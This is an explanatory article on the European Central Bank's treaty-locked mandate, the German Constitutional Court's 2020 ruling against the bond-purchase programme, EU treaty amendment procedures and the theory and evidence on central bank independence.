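# The European Central Bank's treaty mandate and the German Constitutional Court's 2020 ruling on its bond purchases

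## The central bank, the two courts and the bond purchases

The European Central Bank (ECB) sets monetary policy for the countries that use the euro. The treaties of the European Union set its mandate, and they change only if every member state agrees. On 5 May 2020, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court in Karlsruhe (the German court) ruled that the ECB had exceeded that mandate in its largest bond-buying programme. The Court of Justice of the European Union in Luxembourg (the Court of Justice) had approved the programme some seventeen months earlier, and the German court ruled that this approval exceeded the Court of Justice's own powers. Voters cannot remove any of the three institutions involved in the dispute.

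Freshfields' *The ECB's bond purchase programme in the crosshairs* (2020), a law firm's briefing, reports that seven of the eight judges supported the ruling and calls it unprecedented. About 1,750 people had brought the case, according to the list of complainants in the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 5 May 2020* (2020). The formal finding was against Germany's government and its parliament, the Bundestag, for failing to object when the ECB neither assessed nor explained whether the programme was proportionate. In 2026 the same court dismissed two challenges to a later ECB programme because the applicants had not argued them fully enough, as the court's *Inadmissible challenges to the Pandemic Emergency Purchase Programme (PEPP)* (2026) explains.

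### Who sits on the three bodies

The ECB's six-member Executive Board runs the bank from day to day. The Governing Council, made up of those six and the governors of the euro countries' national central banks, sets monetary policy, normally by simple majority. The governors take turns to vote. Those from the five countries with the largest economies and banking systems share four votes, so the head of Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, has no vote a fifth of the time. These rules come from a protocol to the treaties, the *Statute of the European System of Central Banks* (2016), published on EUR-Lex, the EU's online collection of its law.

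The leaders of the member states appoint the Executive Board by qualified majority, after consulting the European Parliament and the Governing Council. Board members serve a single eight-year term, and national governors serve terms of at least five years. Only the Court of Justice can remove a board member, at the request of the Governing Council or the Executive Board, and only for serious misconduct or for no longer meeting the conditions of the job. A country can dismiss its central bank governor only on the same two grounds, and the governor can challenge the dismissal before the Court of Justice.

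The Council of Ministers helps to choose the ECB's board members but cannot dismiss them, according to Angela Knight, who answered for the British Treasury in UK Parliament's *European Central Bank*. Governments can still press board members to resign, as France and Italy did with the Italian member Lorenzo Bini Smaghi in 2011. The ECB replied, in a statement that ForexLive carried, that the treaty sets board members' terms at eight years. Bini Smaghi still left at the end of that year, with more than a year of his term to run.

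Article 7 of the ECB's Statute bars the bank's decision-makers from seeking or taking instructions from any government or EU institution. The bank must publish a financial statement every week and a report at least every quarter, and it must send an annual report to the European Parliament and the EU's other political institutions. These institutions can criticise the bank's reports but cannot order it to act on their criticism.

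The Court of Justice interprets EU law. It has one judge from each member state and a smaller number of Advocates General, who give a reasoned opinion on a case before the judges decide it. The governments appoint both by common accord for renewable six-year terms, under Article 253 in EUR-Lex's *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2016). Since the Lisbon treaty, a panel has first advised the governments on each candidate's suitability, as the EU Panel on Judicial Appointments' *Article 255 TFEU* describes. Under Article 6 of the *Statute of the Court of Justice of the European Union*, a judge loses office only if all the other judges and the Advocates General agree that he or she no longer meets the requirements of the office.

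That protection has had at least one disputed exception. When Britain left the EU in January 2020, the member states declared that the British Advocate General's mandate ended with the country's membership, although her term ran until October 2021. They gave the post to a Greek nominee. The legal scholars Kochenov and Butler regard this as the dismissal of a sitting member of the court on the pretext of Brexit.

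Germany's Federal Constitutional Court checks whether the country's public authorities, including parliament, respect the constitution, the Basic Law. It has sixteen justices in two senates of eight, and the Second Senate gave the 2020 ruling. The Bundestag elects half of the justices, and the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, elects the other half. According to the court's *Tasks & organisation*, election requires a two-thirds majority, and justices serve for twelve years or until the age of 68 and cannot be re-elected. The two-thirds requirement forces parties to bargain. According to the broadcaster DW, the Social Democrats and the Christian Democrats traditionally take turns proposing candidates, though smaller parties have placed some justices too.

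Nobody can appeal against the German court's decisions. Under section 105 of the *Law on the Federal Constitutional Court* (ACE Project's English translation), a justice can be dismissed, except in cases of permanent incapacity, only for a serious criminal conviction or a grave breach of duty, and only if two thirds of the court's members consent. However, the court can take up a case only when somebody complains. Fewer than 2% of the 250,000 complaints submitted between 1951 and 2024 succeeded, according to *Germany's Federal Constitutional Court*.

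So judges hold most of the power to dismiss a sitting member, in Luxembourg for the Executive Board and the Court of Justice itself, and in Karlsruhe for the German court. Politicians keep influence mainly through reappointment. They can reappoint the judges in Luxembourg, who also have the shortest terms, but not Executive Board members or German justices.

### Who decides and who buys

The ECB and the national central banks of the euro countries form the Eurosystem. Under the Statute, the Governing Council takes the decisions, the Executive Board passes on the instructions, and the national central banks carry out the operations as far as is practical. In the government-bond programme, the ECB made 10% of the purchases itself (8% before April 2016). The national central banks made the rest, each buying the bonds of its own country's public issuers and some issued by international institutions.

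This gives the Bundesbank conflicting obligations. As part of the Eurosystem, it must follow the ECB's instructions. But it is also a German public authority, and the German court holds that no German authority may help carry out an EU act that exceeds the EU's powers. The court could not give orders to the ECB, but it ordered the Bundesbank to stop taking part in the programme after a transitional period of at most three months, unless the Governing Council showed in a new decision that the programme's side effects were not out of proportion to its aim.

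### How buying bonds can raise inflation

Central banks usually steer inflation with a short-term interest rate. By September 2014 the ECB had cut its main rate to 0.05%, which left very little room for further cuts, and inflation was still below the bank's aim. Buying bonds was another way to make borrowing cheaper.

A bond's yield is the return a buyer earns at the current price. Because the bond's payments are fixed, its price and yield move in opposite directions. A government bond that pays €102 in a year's time yields 2% if it is bought for €100. If heavy demand pushes the price up to €101, the yield falls to just under 1%.

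The central bank buys bonds with new money, which it creates in the form of deposits that commercial banks hold with it. The purchases raise bond prices and lower yields. The sellers now have cash that earns next to nothing, and many of them move it into company bonds, shares or loans, which lowers returns there too. Firms can then borrow more cheaply to invest, and households to buy a house or a car. If they do borrow and spend, businesses can charge more, and inflation rises. The ECB gave much the same account of its purchases, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's summary. It said that a larger money supply and easier borrowing would support investment and consumption, and so eventually bring inflation back towards 2%. Any of these steps can fail, since a firm with too few customers, for example, will not expand just because loans are cheap.

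Governments benefit from the purchases before any firm or household does. A finance ministry that issues a new bond has to offer roughly the return that investors can get on its existing ones, and the purchases have just pushed that return down. Investors will also accept less interest if they expect a large buyer to want the bonds later. The ECB probably cannot avoid this, since banks and firms price their own borrowing off government bond yields. The Federal Constitutional Court's press release, *ECB decisions on the Public Sector Purchase Programme exceed EU competences* (2020), lists cheaper government borrowing first among the side effects, followed by healthier bank balance sheets, losses for savers and the survival of firms that would otherwise fail.

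### The Public Sector Purchase Programme

The ECB announced the Public Sector Purchase Programme (PSPP) on 22 January 2015, and the Eurosystem began buying on 9 March. The aim was inflation "below, but close to, 2%" over the medium term. The PSPP was the largest part of a wider programme that also covered company bonds and two kinds of securities backed by pools of loans. The Eurosystem initially planned to spend €60 billion a month across the wider programme until September 2016. The Governing Council then extended the programme several times, and restarted purchases less than a year after they had stopped.

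| Period | Monthly net purchases, wider programme |
|---|---|
| March 2015 to March 2016 | €60 billion |
| April 2016 to March 2017 | €80 billion |
| April to December 2017 | €60 billion |
| January to September 2018 | €30 billion |
| October to December 2018 | €15 billion |
| January to October 2019 | none, but the Eurosystem replaced bonds that matured |
| from November 2019 | €20 billion |

By 8 November 2019 the Eurosystem held €2,557.8 billion of securities under the wider programme. The PSPP accounted for €2,088.1 billion of that, or about 82%.

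Two rules governed whose bonds the Eurosystem bought and how many. The first was the capital key. Each national central bank owns a share of the ECB's capital that reflects its country's population and economic output, and the national banks divided their PSPP purchases in the same proportions. The Bundesbank's share from January 2019 was 26.4%. Heavy debt was not meant to increase a country's share of the purchases.

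The second rule capped the share of any single bond issue that the Eurosystem could hold. The cap began at 25%, and in November 2015 the ECB raised it to 33%, subject to a case-by-case check that the Eurosystem would not gain a blocking minority. The check was needed because when a government cannot pay its debts, its creditors may vote on whether to accept less than they are owed. A central bank with enough votes to block the deal would then be deciding on a government's debt relief.

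Both rules restrict what the ECB can do in a crisis. *The evolution of European economic institutions during the COVID‐19 crisis* argues that applying the 33% limit strictly could severely constrain purchases, and that applying the capital key rigidly would rule out large and lasting support for particular countries.

Issuers also needed a minimum credit rating, with an exception for countries in a financial assistance programme. After a government issued a bond, the Eurosystem had to wait before buying it so that a market price could form, and it kept the length of the wait secret. According to unpublished ECB decisions that the judgment cites, the central banks would share losses on only a fifth of the purchases and bear any others individually.

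In March 2020, the ECB began a separate Pandemic Emergency Purchase Programme (PEPP). *Risk premia and the European government bond market* reports that the ECB had raised the programme's ceiling to €1,850 billion by that December. The German court said that its judgment of 5 May did not concern measures against the pandemic.

### The legal terms

Under the principle of conferral, the EU has only the powers that its member states gave it in the treaties. Those powers include monetary policy for the euro countries, but the states kept the main responsibility for economic policy. An act is *ultra vires* (Latin for "beyond the powers") if the body that adopted it had no power to do so. Such an act may still be good economics and done in good faith.

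Proportionality is a test in three steps. Suppose a town wants to prevent accidents outside a school by closing the road. The first step is to ask whether closing the road would reduce accidents, which it would. The second is to ask whether something milder, such as speed bumps, would work as well. If nothing milder would, the third step is to weigh the gain in safety against the burden on everyone who uses the road, including ambulances. *Towards a More Orderly Application of Proportionality to Patent Injunctions*, a legal article, describes a similar sequence in EU law. It also reports a view that the Court of Justice reviews the EU's own measures less strictly than those of member states, and objects to EU measures only when they are "manifestly" disproportionate. The dispute over the PSPP was largely about the third step.

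Article 123 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU and the ECB's Statute both forbid monetary financing, which is a central bank's direct funding of governments. The central banks may not give public authorities overdrafts or other credit, or buy bonds directly from them. Article 18 of the Statute allows the central banks to buy and sell securities in financial markets, so under the PSPP the Eurosystem bought government bonds only from other investors. The complainants argued that this circumvented the ban. The German court also had considerable doubts but found no manifest breach, partly because of the capital key and the 33% limit.

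Primacy is the rule that EU law prevails over conflicting national law. Without it, any country could escape a common rule by passing its own statute. The German court accepts primacy, and its press release acknowledged that national courts would undermine the principle if they readily ruled on the validity of EU acts. The court also holds that EU institutions would have sole authority over the treaties if national courts never reviewed those acts.

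The two courts have a formal channel for such questions, the preliminary reference. A national court that doubts the meaning or validity of an EU act suspends its case and puts questions to the Court of Justice. The parties, the member states, the European Commission and the institution that adopted the act have two months to submit their views. After the Court of Justice answers, the national court decides the case in light of that answer.

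The German court used this procedure on 18 July 2017 to ask five questions about the PSPP. These included whether markets could be so sure of the Eurosystem's purchases that the programme amounted to monetary financing, whether its size and economic effects took it outside monetary policy, and whether Germany's budget might have to cover other countries' defaults. On 11 December 2018, in the *Weiss* case, the Court of Justice answered the first four questions by saying it had found nothing to affect the programme's validity. It ruled the fifth, on defaults, inadmissible. The German court held a two-day hearing in July 2019. In May 2020 it accepted the answer on monetary financing but refused to follow the one on proportionality.

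## How the treaties lock the ECB's mandate and what can still change

Article 127 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU (TFEU) sets out the ECB's mandate in a few sentences. It makes price stability the "primary objective" of the ECB and the national central banks. They must also support the EU's general economic policies, but only where this does not endanger price stability. If inflation is too high while unemployment is rising, the ECB can bring inflation down gradually, but it cannot stop trying in order to save jobs. The treaties do not define price stability as a specific inflation rate.

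Central bank independence and the ban on monetary financing also support this objective. Besides banning instructions to central bankers, Article 130 commits governments and EU institutions not to try to influence them. Under Article 282, the ECB manages its own finances, so no parliament can put pressure on it by cutting its budget. Article 123 bans monetary financing, so a government that spends more than it collects in taxes has to borrow the difference from investors.

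Only a treaty amendment that every member state approves can change the ECB's mandate. Çınar concludes in *The Monetary Interregnum* that the ECB is much further from the reach of elected politicians than any national central bank. The US Congress, for instance, can rewrite the Federal Reserve's mandate with an ordinary law.

### Two procedures for revising the treaties

Article 48 of the Treaty on European Union, the EU's other main treaty, provides an ordinary and a simplified procedure. The ordinary one has five steps:

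1. A national government, the European Parliament or the European Commission sends a proposal to the Council of Ministers. The Council passes it on to the European Council, which consists mainly of the member states' leaders, and notifies the national parliaments.
2. The leaders consult the Parliament and the Commission, then decide by simple majority whether to examine the proposal. If it would change monetary institutions, the ECB must have its say too.
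3. A convention of national and European parliamentarians, leaders and the Commission agrees on a recommendation by consensus. The leaders can skip this step for a minor change if the European Parliament consents.
4. Representatives of the governments settle the text by common accord.
5. Every member state ratifies the text under its own constitution, which may require a vote in parliament or a referendum.

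A simple majority of leaders can start a revision, but a single state can stop it at either of the last two steps. If four fifths of the states have ratified after two years and others are having difficulties, the matter returns to the leaders, but Article 48 does not let them bring the amendment into force without the states that have not ratified.

The simplified procedure skips the convention and the conference. The leaders adopt the amendment unanimously, and each member state then approves it. According to EUR-Lex's *Revision of EU treaties*, unanimity applies whichever procedure the states use. The simplified procedure can amend only Part Three of the TFEU, which covers the EU's internal policies, and it cannot increase the EU's powers.

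The simplified procedure can change Articles 123, 127 and 130, which are all in Part Three, but it cannot change the whole mandate because the drafters repeated each rule outside Part Three.

| Rule | TFEU, Part Three | TFEU, Part Six | ECB's Statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price stability comes first | Article 127 | Article 282 | Article 2 |
| Independence | Article 130 | Article 282 | Article 7 |
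| No monetary financing | Article 123 | none | Article 21 |

The Statute is a protocol to the treaties and has the same legal rank, but it is not in Part Three. If the leaders used the simplified procedure to amend Article 127 and make employment equal to price stability, Article 282 and the Statute would still put price stability first. In *Thomas Pringle v Government of Ireland* (2012), the Court of Justice held that a simplified amendment must not entail changes to any other part of the treaties. A real change to the objective or to the ECB's independence therefore needs the ordinary procedure.

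The position is a little less clear for the ban on monetary financing, which appears only once in the TFEU, in Article 123. Article 21 of the Statute also sets out the whole ban, so amending Article 123 alone would probably leave it in place. But a government could argue that Article 21 would follow the amended text, because it begins "In accordance with Article 123".

Article 48 also contains a shortcut for changing how the Council votes. The leaders can unanimously replace a unanimity rule in the TFEU with qualified majority voting if the European Parliament consents and no national parliament objects within six months. This could make some later decisions about the ECB easier, but it could not change the mandate.

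Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, adds another barrier to changing the mandate. Article 88 allows the Bundesbank's powers to pass to the ECB on the condition that the ECB is independent and gives priority to price stability. The German parliament added this condition in 1992, before the country ratified the Maastricht Treaty, which laid the legal basis for the euro. Changing it takes two thirds of the votes in both the Bundestag and the Bundesrat. Article 88 binds German authorities, though not the ECB or other countries, so a German government would need both majorities before it could accept a weaker price stability objective. Just over a third of either chamber could block the change for the whole EU.

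### What unanimity does to the odds

Suppose that each of the 27 member states has a 95% chance of agreeing to an amendment, whatever the others do. The chance that all of them agree is 0.95 multiplied by itself 27 times:

0.95²⁷ ≈ 0.25

If all 27 member states must approve an amendment, and each has an independent 95% chance of doing so, the amendment would fail about three times out of four. It would succeed about 76% of the time if each state's chance were 99%, and about half the time if it were 97.5%. If only 22 states, or roughly four fifths, had to approve, an amendment with a 95% chance in each state would succeed about 99.8% of the time, so nearly all of the difficulty in this example comes from the veto.

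Real governments do not decide independently, because they negotiate the text together, watch one another's votes and face many of the same crises. Suppose each state has a 99% chance of agreeing in a crisis and a 91% chance in calm times, and that crises and calm times are equally common. Each state's average chance of agreeing is still 95%, but all 27 now agree about 42% of the time, because they tend to agree at the same times.

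Bargaining can also make amendment harder. Because every member state must approve a change, any of them, including the six that do not use the euro, can withhold approval until it gets something it wants, perhaps on an unrelated matter. Ratification within a state also rarely depends on a single decision-maker, since its parliament, president, constitutional court or voters may each be able to delay it. And governments seldom propose amendments they expect to fail, so the amendments they adopt make the treaties look easier to change than they are.

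### The amendment of 2011

The member states can amend the treaties quickly when they want to. In October 2010, during the euro area's debt crisis, their leaders agreed that they needed a permanent rescue fund. The Belgian government proposed a treaty amendment on 16 December, and the European Council (2011) adopted it under the simplified procedure on 25 March 2011. The amendment added two sentences to Article 136 of the TFEU. They allow the euro countries to set up a "stability mechanism" for use when the stability of the whole euro area requires it, and they require strict conditions for any help. The fund that followed, the European Stability Mechanism, could initially lend up to €500 billion.

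National approval took longer. The dates in the Treaty Database's *European Council Decision amending Article 136 of the Treaty*, a Dutch government record, show that Slovenia approved the amendment first, in October 2011, and that 26 of the then 27 states had done so by 13 November 2012. The Czech Republic was last, on 23 April 2013. Its president, Václav Klaus, had refused to sign, and his successor signed soon after taking office. The amendment entered into force on 1 May 2013, four months later than planned. The process took a little over 28 months from Belgium's proposal, which was slow for a response to a debt crisis, though quick for a text that 27 countries had to approve.

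Thomas Pringle, a member of the Irish parliament, sued to stop Ireland from taking part. He argued that the amendment altered the EU's powers, so it did not qualify for the simplified procedure. Ireland and nine other governments replied that the Court of Justice had little or no power to review this, since it cannot rule on the validity of the treaties. The Court held that it could check whether the leaders had respected the limits of the simplified procedure. The full court decided the case in under four months.

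The judges then had to decide whether the rescue fund belonged to monetary policy. If it did, the amendment would have given the states part of a power that Part One of the TFEU reserves for the EU, and only the ordinary procedure would have been lawful. The TFEU does not define monetary policy and describes its objectives rather than its instruments, so the judges looked mainly at the fund's purpose. That purpose was the stability of the euro area as a whole, which they distinguished from price stability. A more stable euro area might help to stabilise the currency, but in their view this indirect effect did not turn economic policy into monetary policy.

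Pringle lost his case. The amendment gave the EU no new power and only confirmed that the euro countries were already entitled to set up such a fund. They did not have to wait for it to enter into force, and the fund opened in October 2012 while the Czech signature was still missing. The episode is therefore weak evidence that the states could revise the ECB's mandate at similar speed. Revising the mandate would require the ordinary procedure, and each state would have to accept a change in the purpose of a powerful EU institution.

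### What can change without a revision

The treaties give no figure for price stability, so the Governing Council chooses one. For many years it aimed for inflation "below, but close to, 2%" (Banque centrale du Luxembourg, *What is the objective of the Eurosystem?*). In July 2021 it adopted a symmetric target of 2%. Banka Slovenije's *Monetary policy* explains that inflation above the target and inflation below it are now equally undesirable.

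Under the old wording, inflation of 1.8% could pass for success, while 2.2% was clearly too high. Both rates now miss the target by the same distance, so at 1.8% the ECB has a somewhat better argument for cheap credit and, if interest rates are already near zero, for buying bonds. No parliament voted on the change. The Governing Council reassessed its strategy in June 2025 and kept the 2% target. It also kept its unconventional tools available, as Çınar notes.

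The 2021 review committed the ECB to taking climate change into account as well. Högenauer and Mendes (2025), in *The ECB's Evolving Mandate and High Independence*, call this a fundamental political choice, because the ECB had previously claimed to be neutral towards the market. Lawyers generally hold that the ECB must coordinate with other EU institutions only when it acts on its secondary objective of supporting general economic policies, so if it classes climate measures as part of price stability, it can largely decide on them alone.

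Elected politicians can also change some of the ECB's rules by ordinary legislation. Article 40 of the Statute, in EUR-Lex's text, lists the provisions that the European Parliament and the Council can amend this way, and Article 129 of the TFEU contains the same list. Most of these provisions are technical, but they include Article 18, the legal basis for the bond purchases. The Parliament and a qualified majority of governments could therefore narrow the ECB's power to buy bonds, for example by capping its holdings of government debt, without changing its objective. If the Commission proposed such a law, the legislators would have to consult the ECB first, but the bank could not veto it.

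A law passed by this route that left the ECB unable to pursue price stability would conflict with provisions that the legislators cannot amend. Article 20 of the Statute also lets the Governing Council adopt other methods of monetary control by a two-thirds majority, so it might replace some of the powers such a law removed. The ECB tried to use the procedure in 2017, when it asked for more power over clearing houses, the firms that stand between buyers and sellers in financial markets. It withdrew the request in 2019 because it disliked the text emerging from the legislators' negotiations.

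Under Article 127(6), the governments can also give the ECB specific tasks in supervising banks, though not insurers. They must agree unanimously in the Council, after consulting the Parliament and the ECB. They did so in 2013, and since November 2014 the ECB has directly supervised the euro area's largest banks. This added greatly to the ECB's power without the ratification by every state that a treaty amendment needs.

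Within monetary policy, the Governing Council can create new programmes on its own. In 2012 it announced Outright Monetary Transactions, a plan to buy the bonds of countries that had accepted a rescue programme. The PSPP followed in 2015 and the PEPP in 2020. In 2022 the ECB added the Transmission Protection Instrument, which allows it to buy bonds without a preset limit if borrowing costs in different euro countries drift too far apart. The ECB has never used Outright Monetary Transactions or the Transmission Protection Instrument, but investors may not sell their bonds if they know that a central bank stands ready to buy.

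The Court of Justice decides whether such programmes fit the mandate, and its interpretation has helped the ECB. Its 2015 judgment in *Gauweiler and Others* concerned the 2012 plan. As Högenauer and Mendes read the judgment, the ECB's primary mandate covers any measure meant to preserve the "transmission mechanism", the chain through which a change in the ECB's interest rate reaches borrowers. If the ECB cuts its rate but Italian firms still pay more for loans because investors fear for Italy's finances, the ECB can argue that its policy is not reaching Italy and that buying Italian bonds would repair the mechanism. The help for Italy's government then counts as an indirect effect. The Court had used the same distinction between direct and indirect effects in *Pringle* to place the rescue fund outside monetary policy, before using it in *Gauweiler* to treat bond purchases as part of monetary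 policy.

Judges can narrow the ECB's freedom as well as widen it, so Högenauer and Mendes probably go too far in concluding that the real limit on the ECB is what it can plausibly justify as serving price stability. The ban in Article 123 mentions only direct purchases, yet both the Court of Justice and the German court have set conditions for purchases from other investors, to stop the ECB from circumventing it. Orphal et al. (2022), in *Interest rates not the money supply*, object that this is a broad reading of the ban and rests on a mistaken theory of how central banks influence prices.

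The unanimity rule makes the Court of Justice's interpretation of the treaties as hard to reverse as the text itself. A parliament that dislikes how a court reads an ordinary law can pass a clearer one. But if the Court of Justice reads Article 127 broadly, governments need all 27 states to agree to reverse it, and a single state that benefits can refuse. This is partly why the German court holds that a sufficiently bold interpretation can amount to amending the treaties without ratification.

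### Where the ECB's independence ends

The ECB is independent of politicians but subject to the law. Elderson, a member of its Executive Board, points out in *The rule of law as a constitutional pillar of European central banking* (2025) that the ECB is taken to court more often than most other major central banks. Courts in most other places hardly review monetary policy.

In 2003, the Court of Justice settled an early dispute over the limits of this independence. The EU had set up an anti-fraud office, OLAF, in 1999, with power to investigate all EU institutions and bodies. That October, the ECB decided that only its own staff would investigate fraud inside the bank. The Commission sued in January 2000, and the ECB replied that the law on OLAF did not apply to it.

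The Commission won the case. According to the Court of Justice's *The Court annuls decisions of the European Central Bank* (2003), the judges held that the ECB is independent so that it can carry out its tasks, and that this independence does not exempt it from every rule of EU law. The ECB had not shown how fraud investigations would hinder those tasks. The law also contained safeguards, since OLAF could open an investigation only on sufficiently serious suspicion. The judgment means that ordinary legislation can bind the ECB, and that if the ECB invokes its independence against a law, it has to explain what the law would stop it from doing.

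In a later case, the same court relied on central bank independence to protect a central banker from his own country's authorities. In 2018 Latvian investigators suspected Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, the governor of Latvia's central bank, of corruption and barred him from performing his duties. He denied the accusations. Both he and the ECB challenged the ban before the Court of Justice under Article 14.2 of the Statute, which limits the grounds for dismissing a governor.

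Latvia had not formally dismissed Bank of Latvia president Rimsevics, but had temporarily banned him from working. The Baltic Times' *European Court of Justice annuls decision suspending Bank of Latvia president Rimsevics* (2019) reported that the judges treated even a temporary ban as relieving a governor of office, because otherwise a government could use a suspension to get round the rule on dismissal. Latvia had not supplied enough evidence of serious misconduct, so the Court of Justice annulled the part of the decision that kept him from his duties, though the criminal investigation could continue.

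The remedy was more surprising than the result, because the Court of Justice normally declares that a country has broken EU law and leaves the country to fix the breach. The ECB had asked only for such a declaration, according to *ECJ annuls a national measure against an independent central banker*, but the judges read Article 14.2 as allowing them to annul the national decision themselves. Elderson describes this as the only case in which EU law lets the Court of Justice annul a national measure.

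The Court of Justice has no such power over a judgment of the German court, but it does have authority over the Bundesbank. Under Article 35.6 of the Statute, the ECB can take a national central bank to the Court for failing to meet its obligations, after giving it a chance to respond and a deadline to comply. As of June 2025, the ECB had never done so. If the Bundesbank had obeyed the German court in 2020 and stopped buying bonds despite the ECB's instructions, the ECB would have had to decide whether to bring the first such case.

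## Whether a central bank's mandate should be beyond the reach of legislatures

Defenders of the ECB's treaty protection start from the temptation for governments to seek cheap credit before an election. Firms borrow and hire, which pleases voters, and most of the price rises come later. In *Central bank independence revisited*, a speech he gave as a member of the ECB's Executive Board, Mersch (2017) argued that politicians who answer to the election cycle tend to act short-sightedly, and so struggle to make a believable promise of low inflation. A trade union that expects prices to rise by 5% will ask for 5% more pay whatever the finance minister has announced.

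If ministers cannot instruct the central bank, a promise of low inflation no longer depends on them. But a parliament that hands over monetary policy by ordinary law can take it back the same way, and a trade union negotiating wages knows this. This is the argument for entrenching the mandate, which means placing it where ordinary legislation cannot change it.

The euro area has a further reason to protect the mandate, because one monetary policy serves many national budgets. Mersch argues that national decision-makers therefore need a stable anchor in the treaties. Van der Sluis (2025) writes in *Who needs accountability?* that Germany and the Netherlands would not have joined a currency union without a highly independent central bank. If a majority could rewrite the mandate, heavily indebted members could vote for inflation that shrinks their debts at the expense of savers elsewhere. Because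 treaty changes require unanimity, any country that gave up a sound currency can veto such a change. This is a strong argument for the unanimity rule, but it concerns a bargain between states and would not justify a similar restriction within a single country.

### The commitment model

The underlying economic theory comes from Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). In one of its examples, a government wants nobody to build on a flood plain. It can announce that it will never pay for dams there, but once houses are standing, protecting them is the best thing to do. People who foresee this build anyway. A law against building there would have prevented the houses and made the dams unnecessary.

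The government in this example is sensible and considers the whole future each time it decides, but it has no way to ensure that its later decisions take account of how people's expectations shaped their earlier choices. The background paper to the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics describes this as a problem of time consistency.

Kydland and Prescott applied the same reasoning to inflation, and Barro and Gordon (1981), in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model*, developed it further. In a simple version, the policymaker wants to make the following loss as small as possible:

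L = π² + λ(y − k)², where y = π − πᵉ

- π is inflation in per cent, measured from its ideal rate, here zero. Squaring it makes large deviations disproportionately costly.
- πᵉ is the inflation that people expected when they agreed wages and loans.
- y is output, in per cent above its normal level.
- k is how far above normal the policymaker would like output to be. It is positive because taxes and unemployment benefits, among other things, keep employment lower than society would like.
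- λ is the weight of the output goal relative to the inflation goal.

The equation for y means that only unexpected inflation raises output. If prices rise by 3% after workers have agreed to a 1% raise, labour becomes cheaper relative to prices and firms hire. If workers expected the 3%, their wages already include it.

Let λ be 0.5 and k be 4. A policymaker with discretion chooses inflation after people have formed their expectations, so it treats πᵉ as fixed. It raises inflation until the harm from a little more equals the benefit from extra output. In symbols, it sets the derivative of the loss to zero:

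2π + 2λ(π − πᵉ − k) = 0

π = λ(πᵉ + k) / (1 + λ) = (πᵉ + 4) / 3

| Inflation people expect | Inflation the policymaker chooses | Output above normal | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 5.33 |
| 1 | 1.67 | 0.67 | 8.33 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 12 |
| 3 | 2.33 | −0.67 | 16.33 |

People who expect zero inflation get 1.33, so they will not go on expecting zero. Only an expectation of 2 comes true, because setting πᵉ equal to π in the formula gives π = λk = 0.5 × 4 = 2. Output is then at its normal level, and the loss is 2² + 0.5 × (0 − 4)² = 4 + 8 = 12.

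If the policymaker instead commits to zero inflation before anyone signs a contract, and everyone believes it, inflation and expected inflation are both zero. Output is normal, just as it was when the policymaker was free to choose, but the loss is 0.5 × (0 − 4)² = 8, which is 4 lower.

The table also shows why the promise is fragile. A policymaker whom people trust to deliver zero can cut its loss from 8 to 5.33 by breaking its word. In a later paper, Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, asked whether the fear of losing a good reputation could take the place of a formal rule. Suppose the public reacts to a broken promise by expecting inflation of 2 the following year and then forgives. In the numerical example, cheating gains 2.67 this year and costs 4 the next. A policymaker that gives next year's loss at least two thirds of the weight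 of this year's will keep its promise. A minister with an even chance of losing office by then may not. (In Barro and Gordon's own version, which values surprises a little differently, reputation can hold inflation below the discretionary rate but not quite at the ideal one.)

In 1985, Kenneth Rogoff proposed a different remedy, appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. If the banker's λ is 0.1 instead of 0.5, inflation falls from 2 to 0.4. Society's loss, measured with its own λ of 0.5, is then 8.16, which is nearly as low as under a perfect commitment.

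So independence alone does not lower inflation in this model. The policymaker in Barro and Gordon's account already shares the public's preferences, and an independent central bank with the same preferences would also produce inflation of 2. To lower inflation, the bank needs a different goal or a rule it cannot break. Högenauer and Mendes (2025) report in *Maastricht Overcome* that the economist James Forder saw an inconsistency in the theory, which treats politicians as self-interested and central bankers as virtuous. A price stability mandate partly answers his objection, because it gives outsiders a standard for judging central bankers.

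### Independence and inflation in practice

An early study by Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers in 1993 found that, among sixteen developed countries, those with more independent central banks had lower and steadier inflation without weaker growth. A year earlier, Alex Cukierman and two co-authors had also studied developing countries. Legal independence made no visible difference to inflation there, but inflation was higher where central bank governors were replaced often.

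In his speech *Central bank independence*, Bundesbank president Nagel (2026) reviews this research and the main objection to it. Adam Posen argued in the mid-1990s that financial firms usually oppose inflation, and that countries where they have influence get both an independent central bank and stable prices. Germans who remembered the hyperinflation of 1923 might have insisted on low inflation under any law. Nagel accepts that such preferences explain part of the correlation, but concludes that most studies that deal carefully with the problem still find an effect, though often a smaller one.

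The studies in his footnotes give more mixed results than that. Jeroen Klomp and Jakob de Haan found a significant effect in only a minority of more than 100 countries. Of two later papers that separated rich countries from developing ones, one found the effect only in the developing countries and the other only in the rich ones. *An Analysis of Monetary Policy Evidence and Theory through Meta-Analyses* (2025) describes a meta-analysis of 294 estimates that points to lower inflation overall. For countries outside the former communist bloc, however, the pooled studies do not establish that the effect differs from zero, possibly because journals prefer to publish striking results.

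Newer work uses a better design, following countries through time. *Tolerable Inflation, Intolerable Uncertainty* (2026) examines 89 reforms between 1968 and 2023 that made central banks considerably more independent. It compares each country with its own previous five years and with countries that had not yet reformed. In the first five years after reform, nothing changed. In years five to nine, inflation was about a quarter less variable, and the result held up in seven alternative versions of the test. A country's permanent dislike of inflation cannot explain this, since it was also present before the reform. But a growing dislike could have produced both the reform and the later stability, and the five-year delay leaves time for other reforms to have contributed to the stability.

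Other recent studies also find that the effects take time. *Long run inflation* (Athanasopoulos, Masciandaro and Romelli, 2025) finds a much larger effect on inflation in the long run than in the short run. Research on the ECB's own blog, summarised in Cyprus Mail's *ECB warns central bank independence key to price stability* (2026), estimated that an average reform raised credibility by 6% after ten years. That gain is modest, and the researchers measured credibility by how close inflation came to its target, so a central bank that was lucky with oil prices would also score well.

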